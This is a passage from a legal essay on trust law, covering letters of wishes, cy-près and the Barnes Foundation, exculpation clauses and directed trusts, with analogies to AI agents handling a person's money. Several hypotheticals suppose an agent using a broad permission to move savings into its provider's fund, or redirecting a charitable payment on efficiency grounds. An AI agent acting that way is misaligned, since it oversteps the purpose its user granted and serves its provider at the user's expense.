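The best reply is that the prospect of review can make a trustee careful before anyone sues. Trustees can also ask a court first. In the California Court of Appeal's *Phipps v. Venton* (2021), a trustee whose trust was running low asked permission to cut a widow's payments to $2,500 a month, partly to keep something for the later beneficiaries. She objected and had a hearing before her income fell, but the trial court allowed the cut and the appeal court upheld its decision. The parties can also settle many disputes without a judge.

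Time limits on lawsuits give trustees another reason to be open. In Massachusetts, a beneficiary generally has six months to sue over a matter after receiving a final account that fully discloses it. If the trustee hides the matter, the trustee can face a lawsuit for years.

This reply is fairly convincing for banks, which have many trusts and a reputation to protect, but weaker for a relative serving as trustee who has never heard of the duty to inquire. Farr's conduct also counts against it. He was an experienced lawyer, but despite the threat of review he asked Cappy once to explain his needs in writing and then did nothing to investigate them for nine years. No one knows how many trustees behave better because of the threat of review.

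A ruling against an AI agent's provider could do more than the ruling against Farr, which fixed one trust, because it could lead the provider to change how its software treats every customer. By then, the software may have made the same mistake with all of them.

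## Letters of wishes and outdated instructions: Grand View v Wong and the Barnes Foundation

Sara had died three years before Cappy Marsman asked for money in 1974, so his trustee couldn't ask her how generous she had meant to be. Many trusts last far longer than hers. A settlor can leave the trustee binding terms in the trust document or a letter of advice. Binding terms are hard to ignore, but they may stop making sense as circumstances change. A trustee can adapt advice more easily, but may follow it too closely or hardly at all.

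### What a letter of wishes is for

Lawyers call this kind of advice a letter of wishes. It usually accompanies a discretionary trust, in which the settlor names a group of possible beneficiaries and the trustee chooses who gets what. In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008), the leading English case, Mr Justice Briggs described it as a way for settlors to ask trustees, without binding them, to take certain matters into account. According to *Letters of Wishes* (Harrison, 2025), most letters concern who should get income and capital, and they usually state that they aren't binding.

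Suppose Ruth puts £200,000 in trust for her great-nieces and great-nephews. Her letter might ask the trustee to pay for education before anything else, and to be careful with the eldest, who gambles.

Briggs gives two advantages of keeping such requests out of the trust document. One is flexibility. If "education first" were a binding term, the trustee might have to pay for one child's master's degree while another couldn't afford medical treatment. The other is privacy. Beneficiaries can normally see the trust document, and Ruth may not want the eldest to read what she thinks of his gambling.

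The trustee still has to take the letter seriously. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), Lord Walker of the UK Supreme Court said that the settlor's wishes are always a material consideration when trustees use their discretion. But he added that a decision would be open to serious question if those wishes displaced all independent judgment.

### Trustees who signed whatever the settlor sent

The trustees in *Turner v Turner* (1984) used no judgment. A farmer had set up a discretionary trust that he didn't understand, with family friends as trustees. They thought their only job was to do as he asked, and that reading the documents he wanted them to sign would be prying. Three of those documents gave away trust property.

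Mr Justice Mervyn Davies held that all three were void. Trustees have a duty to consider a decision before they make it, and these trustees "merely signed when requested". Whether the farmer's choices were sensible didn't matter, because the trustees had the power to choose and hadn't made a choice. Lord Walker suspected that some offshore trust companies come close to the same attitude. Their staff may know little about the settlor and even less about the family.

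While Ruth has capacity, an AI agent that pays her bills should normally do what she tells it. Obedience becomes a fault when the agent's job is to choose between several people, or to decide for someone who can no longer change her mind. In those cases, an agent that treats everything Ruth ever typed as an order would be a poor substitute for a trustee. It would help if she could mark some statements as limits and others as preferences, as an English donor can in a lasting power of attorney.

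### Whether beneficiaries can read the letter

*Breakspear* arose from a family dispute over a letter of wishes. Basil Dunning arranged a trust in January 1995 for himself, his children and anyone the trustees later added. That March he signed the letter, and the trustees added Patricia, whom he later married, as a beneficiary. He died in 2002, but his children did not learn of the trust until January 2005. Three of them then asked to see the letter, and the trustees refused, partly because they thought disclosing it would cause discord in the family.

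Briggs held that trustees are generally entitled to refuse to disclose a letter of wishes. For more than 150 years, English courts had let trustees keep the reasons for their discretionary decisions confidential. This lets trustees ask discreetly about a beneficiary's illness, for example, and gives disappointed relatives less to sue over. A letter of wishes is confidential too because it exists to help trustees make these decisions.

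The trustees can still disclose the letter if they think this would serve the beneficiaries, and Briggs doubted that a settlor could properly forbid disclosure. A letter might accuse a beneficiary of something that would make him less suitable to receive money, and the trustees may be unable to check the accusation without putting it to him.

Briggs read Basil's letter in private and found the trustees' refusal to disclose it reasonable. He ordered disclosure anyway, because the trustees planned to ask a court to approve the final division of the fund, and the children would need the letter to argue their case at that hearing. Without that plan, he would have upheld the refusal.

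Underhill and Hayton, a standard textbook on trusts, had argued for more openness. Beneficiaries who don't know what the settlor wanted can hardly show that the trustees ignored it. A New Zealand judge had also suggested that trustees should normally disclose these letters unless they can justify keeping them secret.

Secrecy can also hide the fact that a letter of wishes is out of date. According to one of the trustees, Basil said before he died that he wanted to change his letter, but he was too ill to get round to it. If that trustee had kept quiet, the children might never have found out.

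### When the settlor left no letter

Trustees without a letter of wishes must work out what the settlor wanted from other evidence. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, the Bahamas and several other places, dealt with such a case in *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another (The Bahamas)* (2025). The trustee had moved about 98% of a family trust's assets, some $402 million, into new trusts that excluded one of the beneficiaries, a widow named Ashley Dawson-Damer.

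The settlor was a company, and its three directors had all died before the trial. The trial judge inferred from other witnesses and old documents that the directors had meant the money mainly for the next generation, and the Privy Council accepted this. It also held that the trustee had breached its duty by deciding without up-to-date information about Ashley's needs and wishes, but it let the transfers stand. Ashley was already very wealthy, the trustee had left 2% in the old trust as a safety net for her, and, given what the settlor wanted, she couldn't show that better information might have changed the decision.

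The settlor's wishes therefore helped to save a decision that the trustee had reached carelessly, so the evidence for those wishes matters. In this case, much of it came from people who had advised or worked with the trustee, though Ashley could cross-examine them.

### Grand View v Wong: a transfer the words allowed

In an earlier Privy Council case, *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), the founders' wishes were not enough to make a transfer valid. The brothers YC Wang and YT Wang had built Formosa Plastics Group, one of Taiwan's largest businesses. On 10 May 2001 they arranged two trusts in Bermuda. The Global Resource Trust, which soon held about $90 million in company shares, was for their children and later descendants. The other was named the Wang Family Trust, although no family member could benefit from it. It was a purpose trust, which pursues stated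 aims rather than benefiting particular people. Its aims were to support the company and charitable causes, and it held about $567 million in shares.

Clause 8 of the Global Resource Trust allowed the trustee to add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons" as a beneficiary. Another clause made the trustee's powers "absolute and unfettered". Whatever remained after 100 years would go to the founders' descendants.

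By 2005 the founders had decided to keep their large personal shareholdings in the company, which their children would eventually inherit. They therefore no longer saw a need for a private trust to benefit the children or give them a reason to care about the business. The trustee's board agreed, and that September it added the trustee of the purpose trust as a beneficiary, excluded every descendant and gave the whole fund to the purpose trust.

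Four of the five directors were the founders' children, so they were giving up their own chance of money from the trust. The fifth was a long-standing colleague of the founders. Nobody asked a court to approve the transfer, although Lord Richards, who wrote the Privy Council's judgment, called it "a momentous decision".

YC's eldest son, Winston Wong, sued in 2018. A Bermuda judge held that the transfer was void, but Bermuda's Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, largely because clause 8 was worded so broadly. The Privy Council restored the judge's decision. By the time of the Bermuda appeal, the family trust's original holding was worth about $560 million.

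### The proper purpose rule

Under the proper purpose rule, a fiduciary may use a power only for the purposes the settlor granted it for, even if the power's wording covers the act. Courts used to call a breach "fraud on a power", but Richards preferred to drop the phrase because a trustee can break the rule without acting dishonestly.

The court first checks whether the wording of the trust document allows the act. If it doesn't, the act fails. If it does, the court compares the trustee's actual reason for acting with the purposes of the power, which it determines from the document and the circumstances when the settlor created the trust.

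The wording of clause 8 allowed the board, in principle, to add the trustee of a purpose trust, because the trust document defined "person" to include someone acting as a trustee. No one disputed the board's reason, which was to remove the whole family and end the trust.

The transfer failed because Richards found that the founders meant clause 8 to further the interests of one or more of the beneficiaries. The document named only their descendants as beneficiaries, both during the trust's 100 years and afterwards. On the same day, the founders had put a much larger sum in a separate, unconnected trust for public purposes. Although they had strong views about giving wealth back to society, they had set this part aside for the family.

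The wide wording had a more ordinary explanation. The trustee might want to add a descendant's husband, a stepchild or a charity to which a beneficiary felt a moral obligation, or need to exclude someone whose status as a beneficiary was causing a tax problem. None of these uses would require a power to disinherit everyone.

For the purposes of the case, the court assumed that the trustee's evidence about the founders was true and that the board was therefore right about what they wanted in 2005. Richards accepted that trustees can consider wishes a settlor expresses later, but such wishes can't change the purpose of a power, because beneficiaries have rights from the day the trust begins. The founders had given the shares away and couldn't redirect them by telling the trustee they had changed their minds.

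Winston Wong's side had asked for a stricter rule, under which no trustee could ever use such a power to destroy the basic character of a trust. Richards rejected it because some settlors do intend a trustee to have that much freedom, as when a trust names beneficiaries whom the settlor plainly never meant to benefit. Without that rule, a trustee can't always tell from the words of a power how far the power extends. The Bermuda judges disagreed about this document, so a trustee has good reason to ask a court before moving the money.

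The rule is also relevant to the permissions people give software. A payment system could have confirmed that clause 8 covered the Wang transfer, but it could not have told that the transfer defeated the trust's purpose. Ruth might click "allow all transfers" so that an AI agent can pay her bills from whichever account has enough money. If the agent then moved her savings into a fund run by its provider, the permission would cover the transfer even though she gave it for a different purpose.

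### Changing the purpose or the means

A trustee with a good reason can set aside a letter of wishes, but not a binding term. Old terms cause most trouble in charitable trusts, because these trusts can last forever. Courts have two ways to change such terms. *Cy-près*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", replaces a charitable purpose with a similar one. Equitable deviation keeps the purpose but changes the means.

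Suppose Ruth's great-grandmother left money to treat local children with polio at a clinic on Mill Street. If no local child has polio any more, a court could use cy-près to let the trustee treat another childhood disease. If there are still patients but the building floods every winter, the court could use deviation to let the clinic move.

The Uniform Trust Code has a section for each.

| | Equitable deviation (section 412) | Cy-près (section 413) |
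|---|---|---|
| Which trusts | Private and charitable | Charitable only |
| When a court can act | A change would further the trust's purposes because of circumstances the settlor didn't anticipate | The charitable purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful |
| Easier test for administrative terms | The existing terms are impracticable or wasteful, or impair the trust's administration | None |
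| Guide for the new terms | The settlor's probable intention, as far as practicable | The settlor's charitable purposes |

A trustee who wants a change will usually prefer to describe it as a change of means, since the original purpose may still be achievable. Much therefore depends on how broadly the court describes the purpose. Moving the clinic defeats the great-grandmother's purpose if it was "to treat children on Mill Street", but is only a change of means if it was "to treat children".

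### The Barnes Foundation

Judge Stanley Ott faced that problem in Pennsylvania with an art collection worth billions of dollars. Albert Barnes, a Philadelphia chemist and businessman, bought works by Matisse, Renoir, Van Gogh and many others. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Importance of Place* (2006), he taught classes for his factory workers and hung art on the factory walls. In 1922 he set up a foundation to promote education and the appreciation of the fine arts. It displayed the collection in a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. His terms required the pictures to stay exactly where they hung at his death in 1951.

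By 2002 the foundation had used up its $6 million endowment, according to Quimbee's *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation*. It asked Ott's court for permission to expand its board from 5 members to 15 and move the gallery about five miles to central Philadelphia. Three other foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004).

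Before agreeing to the move, Ott ruled in January 2004 that the gallery could relocate only if this was the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes. According to Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*, he told the board to get valuations of the art it didn't display and of Ker-Feal, Barnes's country house, to see how much a sale might raise. The board also had to study whether the new gallery would cover its own costs. Museums regard it as unethical to sell art to fund running costs, but Ott thought that objection might have to give way to what Barnes had asked for.

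That December he found that sales were unlikely to save the foundation and approved the move. He treated the move as deviation. He thought the gallery would keep Barnes's mission and change only how it carried the mission out, according to WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings*.

Critics thought Ott had drawn the line between purpose and means in the wrong place. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage* argues that Barnes created the foundation mainly for the way people would experience the paintings, which a move would inevitably harm. On that view, the building and the arrangement of the paintings were part of the purpose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* defends Ott, noting that he quoted the educational aim in the foundation's charter and that the foundation never asked to abandon it.

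Both readings seem possible. A general statement of aims is normally a better guide to a donor's purpose than a rule about where pictures hang, but most donors don't specify the position of every picture unless it matters a lot to them.

A second criticism is that the people who wanted the move had helped to make it look necessary. The foundation was short of money, but the $150 million was on offer only if the gallery moved. Zaller, in *The Barnes Foundation rulings (Part 2)*, argues that political, commercial and philanthropic interests had in effect taken charge of the foundation, and that the state had budgeted $100 million for the move before the foundation went to court. Ott's demand for valuations partly answered this criticism, because it made the board show what it could raise without leaving Merion.

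Critics also feared that the ruling would deter future donors. Knight (2011), in *Barnes Foundation court ruling*, imagines a living benefactor asking, "If his will was not sacrosanct, what about mine?" It is hard to know how many gifts, if any, the case discouraged. A donor can reduce the risk by explaining the reason for a restriction, so that a later judge has less to guess about.

### Who could argue for Barnes

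Barnes couldn't object himself, and most people who wanted to object for him had no right to join the case as full parties. A group of students opposed the move, but Ott let them take part only as friends of the court, who can offer arguments but can't appeal. He reasoned that the state attorney general already represented the trust, as is usual for charities.

The attorney general's office supported the move before the hearings began, and Ott had to do much of the questioning himself. He wrote that the office had "an absolute duty to probe, challenge and question every aspect" of the plan, in a passage quoted by Broad Street Review. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he had rebuked a deputy attorney general for seeming to be "cheerleading".

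Later challenges also failed. In 2008 the county and a group called the Friends of the Barnes asked the judge to reopen the case, with new proposals for funding the gallery in Merion. He called the Friends' concern "real and commendable" but ruled that they had no legal interest in the matter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes gets go-ahead to move art* (2008). In 2011 he again refused to revisit his decision.

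The court also allowed exceptions before and after the move. In the 1990s it permitted a single international tour to pay for repairs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023) reports that in July 2023 the court let the foundation lend some works and temporarily rearrange others. Each request had its own justification, but together the exceptions removed much of what Barnes had laid down. A judge who hears one request at a time may not notice how little of the original instruction is left.

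### The Buck Trust: a better use is not enough

In 1986, a California court was much less willing to change a donor's plan. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, had left her estate to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. The estate was mostly shares in an oil company, worth around $10 million. After a takeover of the company, its value rose to several hundred million dollars.

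Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States. The trust's manager, the San Francisco Foundation, asked the court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. It argued that Buck hadn't foreseen such a large fund, and that the money would do far more good elsewhere. The attorney general opposed the request, so this time the court heard a determined defence of the donor's terms.

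The court refused to apply cy-près. Marin still had needy people and charities that could use the money, so Buck's purpose was neither impossible nor impracticable. Inefficiency alone wasn't enough. The San Francisco Foundation gave up its role, and a new foundation took over in Marin. Some of the money later supported research institutes there whose work could also help people outside the county.

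The result is frustrating, since a dollar would probably have helped a poor family in Oakland more than it helped most people in Marin. But someone can nearly always find a better use for a charitable gift. If that were enough to change the gift's purpose, trustees and judges would decide how the money was spent after its first use.

The case is a useful warning about an AI agent that places a high value on efficiency. If Ruth gives $50 a month to a local cat shelter, her agent may calculate that the money would save more animals elsewhere. It can tell her so, but it shouldn't redirect the payment, even if it has evidence that she cares about animals in general.

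### A court decides, after notice

In both American cases, the trustee had to ask a court before changing anything. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee or beneficiary can ask a court to modify a trust. A living settlor can also ask for cy-près, and the attorney general has the rights of a beneficiary in charitable cases. The people whose interests are at stake must have notice and a chance to object. The old terms remain in force until the court rules, unless the trust document gives someone else, such as a trust protector, the power to amend them.

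This takes the decision away from the person who finds the instruction inconvenient. A trustee may honestly believe that a restriction is obsolete when it is merely expensive or tedious to follow. The hearing also puts the reasons on record before the trustee transfers any money. In the Wang case, the first hearing came more than a decade after the transfer, when both founders were dead.

Court approval is too slow and expensive for most of what an AI agent would do. The Barnes petition took more than two years. If Ruth once told her agent to keep her savings at a credit union, and the credit union cuts its interest rate to almost nothing, nobody will hire a lawyer to modify the instruction. While she has capacity, the agent can ask her. Once she has lost it, the closest equivalent would be for the agent to notify Daniel or someone else she named, explain why the instruction may no longer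 serve her, and leave the savings where they are until that person decides. It matters whom she names because, as the Barnes case showed, notice does little good if the only person who receives it already favours the change.

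## Armitage v Nurse: the duties that no document can remove

A settlor can include an exculpation clause, which excuses the trustee from liability for doing the job badly. Sara Marsman's will had one, so her trustee paid nothing even though Cappy lost his house. The leading English decision on how much these clauses can excuse is *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), in which Lord Justice Millett wrote for a unanimous Court of Appeal.

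### Paula's land

In 1984 Paula Armitage was 17 and stood to inherit farmland from a family trust. A court approved a plan to divide the property early. Her mother took some of the land and £230,000 outright. The remaining land and £30,000 went into a new trust for Paula, who would get the income from age 25 and the capital at 40.

A family company had farmed the land for years. Paula's mother and grandmother were its only directors and shareholders. Paula later sued the trustees, alleging that they had:

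- paid the company £500 a quarter to run her farm, although the trust barred them from benefiting her mother or grandmother except for full value in return
- failed to supervise the company
- sold her land in 1987 for £299,000, which was £175,000 less than its valuation in 1984, without asking why its value had fallen while her mother's land had gained value
- used £200,000 of the trust's money to pay off a bank's charge on her mother's house, and collected too little interest when they got the money back

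Clause 15 of the trust excused a trustee from liability for any loss "unless such loss or damage shall be caused by his own actual fraud". The court had to decide whether the clause would defeat Paula's claim even if everything she alleged was true. It didn't decide whether the trustees had been careless.

### Honest incompetence

Millett held that "actual fraud" here means dishonesty. A trustee is dishonest if he acts knowing that what he does is against the beneficiaries' interests, or not caring whether it is, even if he gains nothing himself. For example, Ruth's trustee would be dishonest if he sold her shares cheaply to help her brother, knowing that this would hurt her.

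A trustee can also break the terms of a trust on purpose and still be honest. Suppose Ruth's trust allows only government bonds, but the trustee buys shares because he sincerely believes she will otherwise run out of money. If the shares fall, a clause like Paula's would excuse him.

Such a clause protects an honest trustee, however "indolent, imprudent, lacking in diligence, negligent or wilful" he has been. Paula's lawyers had called the breaches reckless and wilful, but Millett found that the facts they alleged were consistent with honest incompetence. A claimant has to allege fraud clearly, and Paula's lawyers had not done so.

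They also argued that such a wide clause was void. Millett agreed that every trust has an "irreducible core of obligations", because if beneficiaries can't enforce anything against the trustees, there is no trust. But he held that the core requires trustees only to act "honestly and in good faith for the benefit of the beneficiaries". The core doesn't include duties of care, skill, prudence or diligence.

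A trustee can't use the clause to plan a breach. If he thinks an investment is foolish but makes it because clause 15 will protect him, he is reckless and loses the protection. The clause also protects trustees only against claims for loss, so if one of them had bought Paula's land from the trust, she could have had the sale set aside even at a fair price.

### Whether settlors should have this choice

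Hill (2003), in *The CP 171 Proposals*, defends these clauses on practical grounds. Hill, a barrister who had acted for trustees in *Armitage*, imagines a father who wants to provide for his daughter but fears that her husband will press the trustees for money and threaten to sue them. A wide clause lets the trustees refuse and get a baseless claim thrown out quickly. Without it, a trial might go through decades of paperwork, and if the trustees won, the trust would pay any costs they couldn't recover from the claimant. Hill accepts that the clause will also block some good claims, but thinks the settlor should decide whether to take that risk, since the father needn't give his daughter anything.

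Another argument is that fewer people would serve as trustees without this protection. This is convincing for an unpaid nephew, but less so for a bank, which can buy insurance and include the cost in its fees. Jersey has banned clauses that excuse gross negligence since 1989 and Guernsey since 1991, and both still have plenty of professional trustees. Hill replies that full insurance for a very large trust may be unaffordable, but a cap on the trustee's liability would solve that problem without removing liability entirely.

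Millett acknowledged that many people thought the clauses had gone too far. They let professional trustees escape liability even for gross negligence, though the same professionals would never exclude liability for ordinary negligence in their other work.

The argument from the settlor's choice also assumes that the settlor actually chose the clause. Clause 15 came from a standard book of legal forms. The court treated Paula as one of the settlors, but she was 17, and a barrister and a judge had approved the trust for her. Many adults probably don't read such a clause closely either, and the loss often falls on a beneficiary who had no say in the clause.

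Legislation on unfair contract terms doesn't help beneficiaries challenge clauses that protect trustees. In *Baker and Another v J E Clark and Co (Transport) UK Ltd* (2006), a widow sought insurance benefits that she said her husband should have received. The court rejected her argument that the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 invalidated the clause protecting the trustees.

### Three judges against two

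The question came up again in *Spread Trustee Company Limited v Sarah Ann Hutcheson and others* (2011), a Privy Council appeal from Guernsey. Beneficiaries of two trusts claimed almost £53.5 million from a professional trustee, partly for failing to investigate breaches by earlier trustees. Some of the alleged failures happened before Guernsey's ban took effect, so the judges had to decide whether the island's older law let a trust excuse gross negligence.

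In *Spread Trustee v Hutcheson*, the Privy Council held by three to two that Guernsey law had let trustees exclude liability for gross negligence before a statute banned it. Lord Clarke, for the majority, thought a Guernsey court would have followed English law, and that *Armitage* stated English law correctly. But he didn't accept all of Millett's reasoning in *Armitage*. Millett had found no Scottish authority against excusing gross negligence, whereas the majority accepted, for this appeal, that Scots law forbids excusing it. Millett had also quoted a Victorian judge's remark that gross negligence is just negligence "with a vituperative epithet". Clarke pointed out that English law does distinguish the two elsewhere, for example in manslaughter.

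Both sides accepted that a trust could excuse ordinary negligence. Clarke's better argument was that, if so, it is hard to see why a trust could not excuse gross negligence too. Clarke thought that any line between the two should come from legislation.

Lady Hale dissented, partly because English law had been unsettled before *Armitage* and the UK Supreme Court had never considered whether that case was right. Lord Kerr also dissented. He said that people appoint trustees to have someone responsible look after property for others, and he thought that excusing gross negligence was "wholly destructive" of that relationship. He answered Millett's comparison with contracts by pointing out that the person who suffers from an exclusion in a contract has usually agreed to it.

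Kerr's account is closer to what most people would expect from a trustee they pay. But the majority has the better case for leaving any change in the rule to a legislature, which could treat paid and unpaid trustees differently, as a court would find hard to do.

### The Law Commission's retreat

Parliament has not changed the rule. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, first proposed in its consultation to stop paid trustees from relying on clauses that excuse negligence. Its *Trustee Exemption Clauses* (2006) instead recommended a rule of practice, under which a paid trustee must take reasonable steps to make sure the settlor understands such a clause before including it. Djanogly (2010), then a justice minister, accepted the recommendations on the government's behalf. The professional bodies for solicitors, accountants and trust practitioners have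 adopted versions of the rule of practice.

Professional Pensions' *Ombudsman calls trustee clauses* reports that the pensions ombudsman, David Laverick, called it "quite wrong" that the commission hadn't acted to stop professional trustees benefiting from some of these clauses.

The rule gives some help to a settlor like Ruth, who might refuse the clause or choose another trustee once she understands it. It does little for her great-nieces and great-nephews, who would bear the loss without having heard the explanation. Professional bodies enforce the rule through discipline, so a trustee who breaks it doesn't automatically lose the clause's protection.

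Hill had suggested something stronger for family trusts, despite having won *Armitage* for trustees. A paid trustee would have to prove that the settlor understood and wanted the clause, much as someone who prepares a will in their own favour must prove that the person making it knew and approved of its contents.

### The American limits

The American Uniform Trust Code has a rule much like Hill's. Under section 1008, a clause can't excuse bad faith or reckless indifference to the trust's purposes or the beneficiaries' interests. It also fails if the trustee obtained it by abusing a relationship of trust with the settlor. A trustee who drafted the clause must prove that the settlor was adequately told about it, as Massachusetts requires, and also that it is fair.

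Section 115 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act sets a similar limit for agents. Ruth's document can't excuse Daniel for acting dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference to her best interest or the purposes of the power. A clause he obtained by abusing her trust in him fails too. But section 115 doesn't put the burden of proof on an agent who drafted the clause. If Daniel downloaded a form, added a clause protecting himself and gave it to Ruth to sign, anyone challenging the clause would have to show that he had abused her trust.

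Suppose Ruth's trust contains the widest clause the law allows, and the trustee loses some of her money:

| What the trustee did | England | Jersey or Guernsey | US state with section 1008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left £50,000 for a year in an account that paid no interest, by oversight | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Put everything into one company without reading its accounts, but sincerely expected it to do well | Excused | Not excused if this was gross negligence | Excused unless this was reckless indifference |
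| Suspected that the investment manager was stealing, and chose not to find out | Not excused | Not excused | Not excused |
| Sold shares cheaply to help Ruth's brother, knowing it would hurt her | Not excused | Not excused | Not excused |

The choice of law matters most in the second row, and a beneficiary is probably more likely to have a careless trustee than a dishonest one.

### Clauses that remove the duty to look

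A trust can also protect its trustee by removing a duty. Mondaq's *Recent developments in the law relating to trustee exoneration clauses* explains that this differs from an exculpation clause, which excuses a breach, because a trustee cannot breach a duty that has been removed.

The best-known clauses of this kind concern companies. In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank* (1980), an English court held that trustees who control a company must stay informed about its business and step in if the directors are about to do something reckless. Many trusts now contain "anti-Bartlett" clauses, which remove or restrict both duties. They suit settlors who want to keep running the company, and trustees who know little about its business.

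Farrer & Co's *Bullion in an unlocked room* discusses how far these clauses can go. In *Zhang Hong Li v DBS*, a company owned by a trust lost money on poor investments. The lower courts in Hong Kong held that the trustee still had a "high-level supervisory duty" to intervene when no reasonable trustee would stand by. In 2019 the Court of Final Appeal rejected this duty as ill-defined and outside the bargain between settlor and trustee. The trustee had to act only if it actually knew of dishonesty in the company, and there was none.

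That seems fair, because the settlor had kept much of the control and the trust allowed speculative investments. But Jersey law, which governed the trust, doesn't let a trust excuse gross negligence. By removing the duty to supervise, the clause did what an ordinary exculpation clause could not have done.

A nearly identical clause failed to protect the trustee in *Credit Suisse Trust v Ivanishvili*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2024. Patrice Lescaudron, a Credit Suisse banker, managed a trust fund for Bidzina Ivanishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia. Lescaudron took about $79 million and lost far more on bad investments. By 2008 the trustee, an affiliate of the bank, knew that money was leaving the trust without its permission. One internal email advised staff not to "rock the boat", and the trustee gave up its enquiries too easily and didn't tell the beneficiaries.

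The Singapore court held that good faith can require a trustee to act. It described a trustee who leaves gold bullion in an unlocked room, then watches a stranger carry it off. Leaving the room unlocked is negligent, but doing nothing to stop the theft is disloyal. If the trustee had told the stranger to stop and the stranger had ignored it, there would probably be no breach of good faith, because the court looks at whether the trustee should have acted, not whether the action worked.

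Farrer & Co point out that a trustee who has no duty to look into a company's affairs will still find it hard to learn of a fraud there. The beneficiaries' protection then depends on the trustee happening to hear about it.

### A state of mind and someone to sue

The core therefore requires an honest state of mind, which a court has to infer from what the trustee knew and did. In *Walker v Stones*, the English Court of Appeal held that a solicitor acting as trustee could be dishonest even if he sincerely believed his conduct benefited the beneficiaries, if no reasonable solicitor-trustee could have thought so. The wording of the clause matters too. In *Barnsley & ors v Noble* (2016), the same court held that a trustee commits "wilful fraud" only if he knows he is breaching his duty or is recklessly indifferent to whether he is.

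The core also requires that the beneficiaries can take the trustee to court. A duty of honesty would give Paula little protection if she could not enforce it.

An AI agent fits neither requirement well. Suppose an agent moves Ruth's savings into a fund with very high fees, and the agent's provider is liable only for dishonesty, as Paula's trustees were. Consumer law might not allow such a term in Ruth's contract. She can't sue the software, and perhaps nobody at the provider thought about her savings, so nobody there had a dishonest belief about them. She would have to show, for example, that someone there had set up the agent to favour the provider's fund, or had seen it make the same mistake for thousands of customers and left it running.

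That last person would be much like the trustee watching the bullion go. But a provider that never checked its agent's decisions might have a better defence than one that did, unless the law also required providers to check and didn't let users waive that duty. The draft AI AGENT Act prevents users from waiving some of its duties.

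## The Uniform Directed Trust Act: dividing power among trustees and protectors

A settlor can give some decisions about a trust to people other than the trustee. If Ruth puts her savings in trust, for example, a bank could hold the money and keep the accounts, her friend Leonard could choose the investments, and Daniel could have the power to replace the bank. American lawyers call this a directed trust because the bank has to follow Leonard's directions. They call people like Leonard and Daniel trust directors, advisers or protectors, depending on the state and the job.

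### Why settlors divide the job

Often nobody is good at every part of a trustee's work. Magill's *Allocating Fiduciary Responsibility* lists common reasons for naming a separate investment adviser. The trust may hold a family business that needs special knowledge, or the settlor may want to keep a longtime adviser who can't or won't be a trustee. To decide on payments, settlors often choose someone who knows the beneficiary well. Cappy Marsman might have kept his house if a friend who saw him every week had decided what the trust paid him.

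Dividing the job can also provide a check on the trustee. A protector may have the power to replace the trustee, veto payments or amend the trust's terms.

### From Bermuda to Delaware

Protectors became common in offshore trusts in the mid to late 1980s, as Briggs and Richards explain in the Privy Council judgment *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (2026). The trustee of a family's Bermuda trust was usually a local trust company that knew little about the family. The protector was likely to be closer to the family, and the trustee needed the protector's consent for important decisions.

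The case concerned family trusts worth billions of pounds. The trustees proposed to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a two-to-one split. The trust documents required the protectors' consent but didn't explain how they should decide whether to give it. The protectors thought the proposal unfair and were inclined to refuse. Two Bermuda courts held that they could only check whether the trustees were acting lawfully. The Privy Council disagreed, holding that protectors like these can refuse consent to a lawful plan if they think it is a bad one, unless the trust document limits their role.

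Briggs and Richards pointed out that the documents let the protectors give up their veto permanently, which would be odd if their job was to catch unlawful acts. They accepted that trustees and protectors might reach a deadlock, but thought the settlors had deliberately allowed for this. The protectors were fiduciaries, so they had to use the veto for the beneficiaries and couldn't use it to extract concessions on other matters.

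Delaware passed the first US statute on directed trusts in 1986. By Magill's count, all but eight states had some law on the subject by 2015, but those laws differed on who was responsible when a trustee obeyed a bad order. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017) is a model law meant to settle such questions. Greenleaf Trust's *Directed Trusts* (2026) counts 17 states that had adopted it by May 2026 and another 19 with some version of it.

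### What the director and the trustee owe

Under the model act, a person is a trust director, whatever their title, if the trust document gives them a power over the trust and they aren't serving as a trustee. The act doesn't cover some powers, including the power to appoint or remove a trustee. Leonard is therefore a trust director, but Daniel isn't if his only power is to replace the bank.

In *Making Directed Trusts Work* (2018), Morley and Sitkoff explain how the act divides responsibility. Both helped lead the drafting committee, so they are well informed but hardly neutral.

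Section 8 gives a director the same duties as a trustee "in a like position and under similar circumstances". When Leonard chooses investments, he owes Ruth the same loyalty and care that a trustee would. The trust document can relax his duties only as far as it could relax a trustee's, so the limits on exculpation clauses apply to him too. If a settlor lets a director order a payment only when a beneficiary asks for one, the director has no duty to act before then.

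Section 9 requires the bank to take reasonable steps to carry out Leonard's orders. The bank isn't liable if an order turns out badly, but it must refuse any order that Leonard has no power to give or that the bank could obey only by committing wilful misconduct itself. This protects the bank much better than delegation would, because a trustee who hires an investment manager must choose and supervise the manager carefully. The bank is still responsible for its own work, so if Leonard orders a sale and the bank forgets about it for a month while the price falls, the bank is liable for the delay.

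The act doesn't define wilful misconduct, partly because states already define it in very different ways. A trustee with reasonable doubts about its duty can ask a court for instructions.

Under section 10, Leonard and the bank must give each other information reasonably related to both their jobs, even if nobody asks. If the bank plans to pay for Ruth's new roof in June, it should tell Leonard before he ties up the cash. Most earlier statutes had no such rule. In *Shelton v. Tamposi*, a New Hampshire case from 2013, a trustee in charge of payments sued the investment directors to make them sell assets to raise cash. The dispute was partly about how much the directors had to tell the trustee.

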